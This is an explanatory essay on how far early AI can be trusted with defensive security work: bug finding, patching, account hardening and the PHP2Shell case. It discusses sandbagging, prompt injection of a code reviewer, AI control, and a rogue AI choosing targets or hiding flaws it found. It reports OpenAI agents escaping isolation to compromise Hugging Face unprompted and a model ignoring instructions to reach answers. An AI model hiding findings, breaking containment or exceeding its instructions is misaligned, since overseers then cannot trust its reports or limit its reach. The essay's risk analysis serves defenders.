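# How aligned must early AI be to be trusted with defensive cybersecurity?

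## What is defensive cybersecurity work, and what does it mean to trust an AI with it?

Defensive cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computer systems and limiting what they can do if they get in. It includes finding and fixing mistakes in software, setting up machines and accounts so that one stolen password does not give access to everything, and watching for signs of a break-in. Skilled defenders are scarce, and people who plan for very capable AI often put this work among the first jobs to hand over to it. They mostly have in mind early AI, meaning the first systems that can do a large share of skilled technical work and that people can still supervise and correct.

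Giving this work to an AI is risky because a system that can find security holes to fix them can also use that skill to attack, and some of the work requires passwords and permissions that an attacker would want. Someone therefore has to decide how well aligned an AI must be before it is given the work. Alignment here means the degree to which a system pursues what its principals, the people it works for, intend. The system's capability and how well its surroundings contain it are separate matters.

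### The three jobs

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, also have to deal with its vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the code or its configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do. An AI can look for these flaws and write patches to remove them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a typical case. The firm's engineers, working with OpenAI's models, privately reported a cluster of flaws in aiohttp, a library that Python programs use to send and answer web requests. One flaw let a cookie have a broader scope than it should after a program saved and reloaded it. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

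An organisation has to harden its infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and accounts it runs on, and then monitor it. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking a publicly available model to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including that outsiders could forge email in his name and that part of the traffic to the site was unencrypted. He then told the model to fix them, and over the next hour it opened a control panel in his browser, changed the settings and moved the site to a different host. Monitoring tools produce a stream of alerts, and somebody has to triage them, which means identifying the false alarms and deciding how serious the real problems are.

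The last job is guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the restrictions its developer put around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting the number of people who can reach the weights on their own authority. Researchers need the weights for their daily work, so under the plan they would work through interfaces that the company can harden against attack. One ordinary task for an AI would be to check a company's accounts and flag any that have privileged access (permissions beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading secrets or changing live systems) for no good reason. Such checks apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires.

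By late 2026, deployed models already do parts of all three jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes among the uses the company supports at governments and cyber agencies. According to Brockman, AI at OpenAI triages almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. He says it also searches the company's infrastructure for ways an attacker could get in, including accounts with too many permissions.

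### From flaw to patch

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026, the Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution because of two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell. The case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary.

When PHP runs out of memory in the middle of a task, it jumps straight to its clean-up routine. As Tom's Hardware explains in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, this can leave behind a half-built piece of data, which the clean-up code treats as if it were complete. This flaw is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a web request crafted to make the server run the attacker's commands. A proof of vulnerability is a step between the two, an input or test that triggers the flaw so that others can reproduce it.

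Years can pass between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Researchers had found several of the PHP bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). The maintainers also debated how to fix them without breaking other people's extensions. Then the security company Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* points out that a human decided where to look, so the AI was not working alone. Still, the judgement that the bugs could not be exploited was reasonable in 2024 and wrong two years later, though the code had not changed in any way that mattered.

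Researchers who find a serious flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainers privately and giving them time to fix it before anyone publishes. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first report of the PHP flaws to 1 August and the patch to 21 October. Between those dates the flaws were zero-days, vulnerabilities with no fix yet. Details became public on 20 October, but Amazon's threat researchers later found that someone had tried to use the flaws against one of the company's decoy servers on 17 October, as TechRadar reported in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. It remains unclear how the attacker knew about them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such embargoes will protect less and less, because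 AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

A patch turns a zero-day into an n-day, a flaw that has a fix but stays open on every system whose owner has not installed it. Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations were on versions without active support. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the exploit is much harder to use on a live system than in a demonstration.

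Many companies come to depend on the same open-source project because the code is free to copy, so a company that needs a common function takes an existing library instead of writing its own. *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* (Centrum.cz) describes how banks, online shops and cloud providers end up relying on libraries that a few experienced programmers maintain, often in their free time. Companies that copy the code have no duty to pay for its upkeep. The PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) records $683,550 in income for the year and ten paid developers, some of them part-time. In May 2026 The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant to fund one full-time security engineer for six months to serve the whole family of PHP projects. A month into the job, the engineer wrote in The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem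 Security Engineering* (2026) that there had not yet been time to help PHP itself much.

A patch to a popular shared library also reaches everyone downstream who installs it, which protects them if the patch is good but can harm them if it is bad.

### Three reasons a security AI might do harm

Suppose an AI reviews a software library and reports nothing, but the library ships with a serious vulnerability. The AI may not have been capable enough to find it. It may have found the vulnerability and deliberately not reported it, which would be an alignment failure (researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging). Or an outsider may have hijacked the AI by placing instructions to approve the code in one of the files it read, which is also called prompt injection. The AI reports nothing in all three cases, but the remedies are largely different.

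Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who the adversary is. A mistake has no adversary, because the AI does not know that its output will do harm. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive and harm that the AI does not try to hide, so misalignment need not involve a plot. In misuse, the adversary is the user. Hijacking does not fit neatly into this scheme, because an outsider gives the orders and the user is one of the victims.

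Mistakes are common and mostly mundane. Trail of Bits found that models rate every flaw as critical unless given explicit guidance, and that project-specific documentation sharply reduces false alarms. The firm also reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had already merged and found 21 regressions, places where the change broke something, as Exame reported in *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). By the firm's own count, none of them weakened a security protection. Testing is meant to catch such errors, and Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on a person's.

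Greater ability does not correct misalignment and can make it worse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* classes an attack by the company's own agents on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, as misaligned activity. The agents were in an internal security evaluation with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them, which would have stopped a less able system, and compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target the firm.

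Alignment also doesn't determine who controls an AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an aligned AGI, a future system with general intelligence, would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid doing so. An AGI would be far more capable than an AI that reviews code, but the same worry applies to both, because a system that faithfully serves its principal is dangerous if a thief can impersonate that principal.

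### An aligned system and a safe arrangement

A company can try to make the AI itself trustworthy, or it can limit the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. Shah and colleagues want both. They want training to produce an aligned model, with a second line of defence in case it doesn't. This second line, which researchers often call AI control, treats the model as a possibly disloyal insider by limiting its access and having people or other programs monitor what it does.

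The open-source programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI works partly in this way. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before it went to a maintainer, and the maintainers kept control over which patches went in. If the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the engineer fails to reproduce it and the report goes no further. But the engineer has nothing to review when the model finds a flaw and leaves it out. Shirudo, a Linux tool from OpenAI and Cisco, is similar. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI and Cisco team up to stop AI-generated security threats*, AI agents use it to build and test a temporary shield for a system that hasn't been patched yet, and security staff control what goes live.

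The model's work on Brockman's website had far fewer safeguards. It changed settings through his own browser, and Brockman says he would not have known offhand how to configure many of them correctly, so he was poorly placed to check the result. Relying on a model this way seems reasonable for a simple personal site, but a hospital should not do it.

### Aligned enough for a task

So "is this AI aligned enough?" has no answer until someone names the task. The demand depends on the access the task gives, the damage that access makes possible, and the share of bad outputs that checks catch before they do harm. A simple product puts these together:

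expected harm = tasks done × chance of a harmful act per task × chance it escapes checks × damage

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI writes 10,000 patches in a year, one in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers miss one harmful patch in 20, and each one they miss costs $110,000 on average. Ten patches would be harmful, reviewers would miss 0.5 of them on average, and the expected harm would be $55,000 for the year.

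The number of tasks matters because AI is cheap to run in bulk. An error rate too low to notice in one engineer's work can cause regular failures across thousands of copies of an AI.

Better alignment lowers the chance of a harmful act, but misalignment is only one cause of such acts. Suppose that of the ten harmful patches, eight are mistakes, one comes from a hijacking and one from misalignment. Perfect alignment would then prevent one of the ten.

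The chance of escape counts only checks that catch a bad act in time to stop it. A log that reveals the act a week later doesn't lower it, though the log may reduce the damage if someone can still undo the change. Without the reviewers, the expected harm in the example would rise twentyfold, to $1.1 million. When checks are weaker, the AI must do harm less often to keep the expected harm the same. Here, it would have to do harm in only one task in 20,000 to bring the expected harm back to $55,000.

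The damage an AI can do depends mostly on its access, which is why least privilege matters. An AI that can only propose a patch can do less damage than one that can install it. Some damage is also permanent, since a company can withdraw a patch but cannot recall stolen weights. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to the human customers for its security models, writing in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

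The product can underestimate the harm from deliberate acts, which are the cases people worry about most. Multiplying averages is accurate only if the factors are independent, so that harmful acts fall on tasks more or less at random. Mistakes may come close to that, but a misaligned AI, or an outsider who has hijacked one, can choose the task where the damage would be worst. Suppose the $110,000 average comes from 9,990 patches that could each do $10,000 of damage and ten, in code that half the web runs, that could each do $100 million. The eight mistakes, scattered at random, still come to about $44,000 in expected harm. The two deliberate acts, if each is aimed at one of the ten critical patches, come to $10 million, even if reviewers are as good at checking those patches as any others.

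A deliberate actor would also look for the place where review is weakest, so one miss in 20 is an optimistic estimate. Some misalignment is less deliberate. A system that has learned reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task) would tend to fail where the measure is easiest to satisfy, which may not be where failure does the most harm. But a low rate of harmful acts over thousands of routine patches is weak evidence about an AI that would behave differently on ten of them.

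## Why is security work often named first among jobs for early AI?

People propose giving security work to early AI despite the risks because waiting is risky too. Software is full of old flaws, and attackers are getting AI of their own.

*Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is a detailed early version of the proposal. It calls for $2.4 billion over three years. About $1.4 billion would pay non-profits to find and fix flaws in open-source code with the best AI available. The other $1 billion would fund groups building AI tools for the people who run computer systems at places like hospitals and power plants. AI companies would also give maintainers early access to each new generation of models.

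IFP's reasoning is economic. A criminal who exploits a flaw in a shared library can make millions from one ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fixing the flaw helps each of the library's users a little, and each can hope that someone else will pay for it, so the work is neglected. AI would make it cheaper. The budget pays for people to inspect flaws and patches by hand, but IFP doesn't discuss whether the AI might work against its users.

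People who worry about misaligned AI can reach the same proposal through a different argument. Suppose AI systems become about as productive as good human researchers, and a company can run thousands of copies. For a while, people can still supervise each copy, and the work the copies do in that period could make the next generation safer. It makes sense to secure the computers before relying on software that monitors an AI, because the software is of little use if the AI can break into it. Much security work also repeats procedures that people have already worked out, so an AI could do it before it could do original research.

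AI companies began acting on the idea in April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI announced its own plan in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI objected to limiting such models to a small group of approved partners and wanted vetted defenders in government and smaller infrastructure companies to have access too. Brockman wrote about "the defender's window" that August, and an open letter on OpenAI's site, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, uses almost the same phrase. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, so it gains if customers feel hurried, but government tests support much of what it claims about attackers.

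### The defender's window

The window is the time when defenders have better AI than attackers. The most capable models have been closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and can monitor or ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long the window lasts.

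*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, directly estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. In a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such simulations. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and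 Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February.

AISI cautioned that the estimate might not hold for later models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would follow. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests that they can. Z.ai announced it in August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Anthropic then tested it on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily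 be due to chance.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded that the models Project Glasswing was meant to get ahead of "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but the US standards agency NIST also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

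A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference on the hardest work. AISI and CAISI tested how far Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, could get in building Chrome exploits. It scored 32% in CAISI's results, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. On easier work, the gap may already have closed. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications it had built for a test. Two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no model from Anthropic.

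The window is also short compared with the time fixes take to reach people. IFP cites an average of 491 days, or about 16 months, for applying critical security updates to hospital equipment. If a defender found a flaw on the first day of a four-month window and the maintainers fixed it that afternoon, a hospital updating at the average pace would still be exposed for a year after attackers had a comparable model, and the published patch would help them find the flaw. Finding flaws earlier does little for this hospital unless someone also speeds up installation. IFP's $1 billion for tools is meant to do that, for example by suggesting edits when a patch clashes with software the hospital already runs.

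If closed models stay four months ahead, defenders also get more than one window. Each new generation gives them a head start on whatever flaws the older models couldn't find. Missing one window is harmful, but the next is still useful.

### The same skill serves attackers

The obvious objection is that an AI good at defence is also good at attack. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. He expects AI companies' restrictions on their models to fail in the long term, because people will share open models that have none. OpenAI also accepts that attackers and defenders often rely on the same skills.

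Schneier (2026) offers a good reply in another essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He argues that AI bug-finding is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the patch for it.

How much defenders gain by searching first depends on whether attackers later find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find and fix 90 before attackers get a model that can find 50. If those are the 50 easiest to find, the defenders have probably fixed them all, but if they are a random 50, about five are still open, and an attacker may need only one. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, since some flaws are easier than others for any model to find.

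The reply also assumes that someone writes and installs a patch. Schneier points out that many internet-connected devices, such as cameras and industrial equipment, have no security team, and some can't take updates at all. He also doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires a wider understanding of the program and more testing. If he is right, better AI would first produce a long list of known flaws, which helps whoever can act on it fastest.

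A related worry is that a company that trains a model to defend software will have a more dangerous model before anyone has safer software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release. The worry about timing seems a good reason to be careful about extra training in exploitation. It is a much weaker reason to avoid using existing models, because general-purpose models now have these skills whether or not defenders use them.

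Some training also helps defenders more than attackers. Brockman says OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write secure code. He wants to use the models' mathematical ability for formal verification, which means proving that a program has a given security property. For example, a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory is of little use to an attacker.

### Protecting other safety work

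A company can spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief who copies the weights can undo much of that training. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, and that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. The same technique would presumably work on stolen weights.

The measures that contain an AI also run on ordinary computers. According to Brockman, OpenAI's agents broke out and reached Hugging Face by combining previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Patching would have helped with the flaws but not the leaked logins.

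The importance of security doesn't by itself justify giving the work to an AI. A disloyal AI could do the most damage in the tasks closest to the model weights, because those tasks need the most access. Fixing open-source libraries carries less of that risk and still helps AI companies, which use those libraries too.

Another argument is that fixing security flaws would make it harder for a rogue AI, one that has escaped its developers' control, to break into the other computers it would need to run on. Critics reply that an attacker vastly more capable than any human would defeat any defence cheap enough to install everywhere. Patches also help less with weaknesses in hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until data in neighbouring cells changes, and software can't fully repair this flaw in the chip.

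IFP is more hopeful and expects that defenders could eventually lock even the most capable attackers out of critical infrastructure. A December 2026 test gives reason for doubt. AISI built a small network for a fictional research company, with extra protection for its administrators and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed. The newer model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. But nobody was watching the network for intruders, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

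The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network every time. Hardening can therefore stop a capable model even if it doesn't stop the next one. This is useful against early AI, which by definition is still weak enough for people to supervise, because a delay gives them time to notice the system and shut it down. I don't expect hardening to protect much against a vastly superhuman attacker, but a plan for early AI doesn't require that.

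A bigger problem for this argument is that the rogue AI might be the one that checked the software. It would then know which flaws it had left out of its reports, and a copy of it might be able to find them again. Defenders get more protection if a different model, or a person, searches the same code.

### How well the work suits AI

Supporters also say that models are already good at security. AISI tracks this by the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

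However, most of these tests measure how well a model can break into systems. A high score shows that a model can find and exploit flaws, but not that it can write a patch that leaves the rest of the program working. The scores are also better evidence for using AI to look for flaws than for letting it run a network. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest that also tested finding flaws, in this case in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. The contest also shows that open-weight models can help defenders, including those the American companies haven't approved.

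People can often check the work too, by running an input that triggers the reported flaw. This is an advantage over tasks like giving strategic advice, where the answer may stay uncertain for years. But a correct finding doesn't show how the model got there or whether it followed its instructions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test of how well the model follows instructions, in which the security company Irregular told it not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way.

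Finally, few people object to secure software, whereas they disagree a lot about what values an AI should have. But major intelligence agencies want some flaws to stay open. Schneier notes that they look for zero-days nobody else knows about so they can use them. Companies and governments also disagree about who should get the most capable models first and who should pay. Broad agreement that software should be secure makes it easier to tell an AI what a good patch is, but it doesn't settle who should control the AI.

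### Urgency and weak checks

If attackers are only months behind, a company may feel it has no time for careful review. Brockman tells defenders to move at "turbo speed", but his practical advice is more cautious. He suggests starting with a scan of one code repository, or a review of old alerts, using an AI that can read but not change anything. A person makes every decision at first. As confidence grows, the AI can comment on proposed code changes, then sort live alerts, and eventually close a narrow class of false alarms without a person's approval.

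Urgency makes delay more harmful, which can justify accepting more risk. If criminals are already using a flaw to shut down hospitals, an imperfect patch today may be better than a perfect one next month. But urgency doesn't make the AI less likely to cause harm or a bad patch less damaging. Someone who argues for dropping a check has to show that the check causes the delay. In IFP's hospital example, an extra week of review would add about 1.4% to the 491 days. Cutting it would save almost no time and remove a chance to catch a dangerous error.

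Keeping an AI within its instructions also takes testing. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most flaws per run, but it also strayed outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, while the other models did so on less than 2.5%. This might matter to a defender, though hardly to an attacker, because a model that strays can probe a system that nobody authorised it to touch. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy, and to be more careful the better it is at attacking. This advice is sensible even when time is short, because organisations can run such a test while the model does read-only work.

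### Where to start

The best reason to start early is that attackers will use open-weight models to search public code whatever defenders do, and today's closed models can find many of the same flaws first. That justifies using closed models on open-source code now, as long as people reproduce the findings and maintainers decide what to merge. It also justifies spending at least as much effort on getting patches installed as on finding flaws.

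The danger of stolen weights is a reason to secure AI companies early, but AI should start with read-only jobs in that work, such as listing accounts that have more access than they need. An AI that can change who has access to the weights could help steal them.

The argument that security work is easy to check supports giving early AI a narrower set of tasks than people sometimes conclude. It applies to a reported flaw that someone can trigger and, less fully, to a patch that someone can test. It doesn't apply to an AI's report that a system has no flaws, and it gives no reason to let an AI run a live network alone. The argument that security work closes off a rogue AI's routes is also limited, because it depends on someone or something other than the suspected AI checking the same code.

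## How does an AI find and repair a flaw in open-source software?

An AI looks for flaws much as a human researcher does, with many of the same tools. It reads the code, guesses where something could go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is right, someone has to change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it.

### Fuzzing, static analysis and agents

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs until it crashes. A fuzzer changes its inputs slightly on each run, and most fuzzers keep the inputs that reach code no earlier input reached. Fuzzing takes little effort, and a crash is good evidence of a flaw. But some flaws don't cause a crash, and others appear only after a sequence of events that random changes are unlikely to produce.

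Static analysis means examining code without running it. For example, a tool can follow data that an outsider controls and raise an alert if the data reaches a command that deletes files. Static analysis covers code that no test runs. However, the tool also analyzes paths the program would never take, so it raises many false alarms.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It opens a file or runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Because it can read comments as well as code, it can notice code that does the opposite of what the programmer intended. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. A comment said to reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the check below it was reversed. A model found the mistake, which had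 shipped in 2023. It would have been hard to find with a fuzzer, because that would have required a special test program that sent and received network messages of many sizes.

Agents can also direct older tools such as fuzzers. Google has fuzzed the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, continuously since 2016, but a flaw in the kernel's networking code survived from January 2022 to March 2026. The flaw appeared only when two parts of the code ran at almost the same moment, and a fuzzer that looks for new code can't measure whether it is getting closer to such an event. Bajaj and colleagues used an agent that identified the related functions and made the fuzzer concentrate on them until the kernel crashed. The agent then took several hours and many failed attempts to work out why.

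### Finding and confirming a flaw

A person usually chooses the project, ideally one that many others depend on. The agent then maps the code, noting where outside data enters and which libraries the project uses, and proposes which parts to examine first. At this stage, the agent could make an honest mistake and skip a part that matters. Nobody is likely to notice, because the agent doesn't report on code it didn't read.

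Next, the agent reads the chosen code and forms a hypothesis about a flaw, for example that a function uses a length without checking it, even though the sender can falsify it. One careful method is to list every place where the program does something dangerous, such as running a command, and check whether hostile data can reach it. The agent also needs to know which threats the maintainers have decided the project will defend against. Without that information, it may report that a function deletes files even when the function is meant to do so.

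To test the hypothesis, the agent builds the program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can break things without affecting other systems. The agent chooses the build settings and commands, and a person decides what the sandbox can reach, including whether it has internet access. If the agent picks settings that nobody uses, it may find a flaw that doesn't affect real users or miss one that does.

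The agent then tries to write a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw. If the input fails, the agent can revise or drop its hypothesis. It can also wrongly confirm a flaw by calling a function in a way that no real program would. Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who found one of the PHP flaws, was unsure at first whether his AI tool had made a mistake, so he checked the result himself, according to Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026).

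A long search may produce hundreds of crashes with far fewer causes. The agent groups the crashes that seem to share a cause, and a person compares each group with flaws the project already knows about. If either mistakes two flaws for one, the maintainers may fix only one and close the report on both.

The agent also proposes a severity rating, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Someone who knows how people use the software should decide the final rating, because the same flaw can be harmless in a desktop tool and critical in a web server. Models tend to rate flaws too high, but people can also rate them too low, as PHP's maintainers did in 2024.

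Bajaj and colleagues found that agents do better when they work through separate steps like these than when simply asked to find flaws in a program. Testing each hypothesis by running the program also greatly reduced false reports.

### From a draft patch to a release

The agent drafts a patch, usually one that changes as few lines as possible, and the maintainers decide whether the approach suits the project. A common honest mistake is to block only the input used in the proof of vulnerability, which leaves other ways to trigger the flaw. The patch could also make the program reject input that legitimate users send.

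The agent then reruns the proof of vulnerability and the project's own tests. If something fails, it revises the patch and tries again. A person decides whether the tests are good enough, since a patch can pass them and still be wrong. For a shared library, someone should also check whether the change breaks the programs that use it most.

An agent can work out whom to contact and draft the report, but a person should approve it before it goes out. Posting it on a project's public bug tracker by mistake would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix exists. Finally, the maintainers merge the patch and release a new version. The merge alone isn't enough, because most users get the fix only when they install a release. Maintainers may also support several older versions, and each needs the fix too.

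### How well AI systems do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested nearly the whole process in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and seven finalist teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. The systems received each project's source code, along with small programs called harnesses that feed inputs into it. In some tasks they also received the recent code change that introduced the flaw.

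The finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and correctly patched 43, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). They also found 18 zero-days that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That is much less than a security engineer's time would cost, but it excludes the work maintainers would have to do before accepting a patch.

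Xu and colleagues then compared ways of building the patching part, using 19 of the competition's flaws in Java programs:

- A fixed workflow always follows the same steps. It finds the suspicious functions, asks a model for a patch, tests the patch and feeds any failure back to the model.
- A single agent chooses its own next step.
- A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents with different roles.
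- Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, has no special design for patching.

Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 flaws, while the best specialised system, a multi-agent design running on OpenAI's GPT-5, repaired 13. Claude Code was also more expensive because it processed much more text. The three-flaw difference is small, and may partly come from the underlying models rather than the designs. Still, the result suggests that a company doesn't need a specialised patching system to get useful patches.

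The task was also easier than most real repairs. Each system started with a working proof of vulnerability, a set of tests and the code change that had caused the problem. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests. Maintainers dealing with a ten-year-old flaw often start without that information, and they also have to consider users whose programs the tests don't cover.

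CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measures an earlier part of the process. An agent gets a project's code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The best agent succeeded on about 12% of them when CyberGym came out in June 2025, and Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the agent starts with a description of the flaw, a high score is weaker evidence that it can find unknown flaws. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can write patches.

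### Why the PHP flaws took so long to repair

The PHP2Shell flaws show how a repair can stall even after the problem is known. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the underlying weakness while fixing an issue reported by an outside audit, according to Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026). The security team worked on several possible fixes but worried about breaking extensions and existing programs. It also wanted consensus, and its discussions repeatedly got stuck, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. The team also had many other duties and feared the consequences of releasing a wrong fix, according to a PHP Foundation statement quoted in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

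Finding a working attack was much faster. Calif began its audit with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026. According to the company's timeline in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), Austin found several routes to an attack on 1 August and reported the first flaw to PHP on 11 August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) instead dates the discovery to 11 August. PHP's developers confirmed on 15 August that his demonstration worked, 16 days after the audit began. The patch came out 67 days later.

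The repair itself took only part of those 67 days, because some of the time went to helping Linux distributors, hosting companies and security firms prepare. But OpenAI said the repair required major changes to the PHP engine, Tom's Hardware reported. PHP can run out of memory at many points, so blocking one attack doesn't necessarily block the others. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September, when the repair had already been the project's top priority for five weeks. The Linux flaw, by contrast, needed only a one-line fix, though it had gone unnoticed for four years.

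The PHP fix also seems to have changed how the language behaves. The hosting company OVHcloud warns developers in *php2shell* (2026) that scripts exceeding their memory limit now stop at once, without running their own clean-up code. A website that records errors in its clean-up code, for example, might need changes. An AI can search for programs that a fix would break, but the maintainers have to decide how much breakage their users should accept.

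AI helped with the repair. The PHP Foundation said it uses AI to validate reports and group those that share a cause, though a person makes every decision and works on every patch. OpenAI has since proposed a process for similar cases in which its most capable models look for ways around each draft fix, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026).

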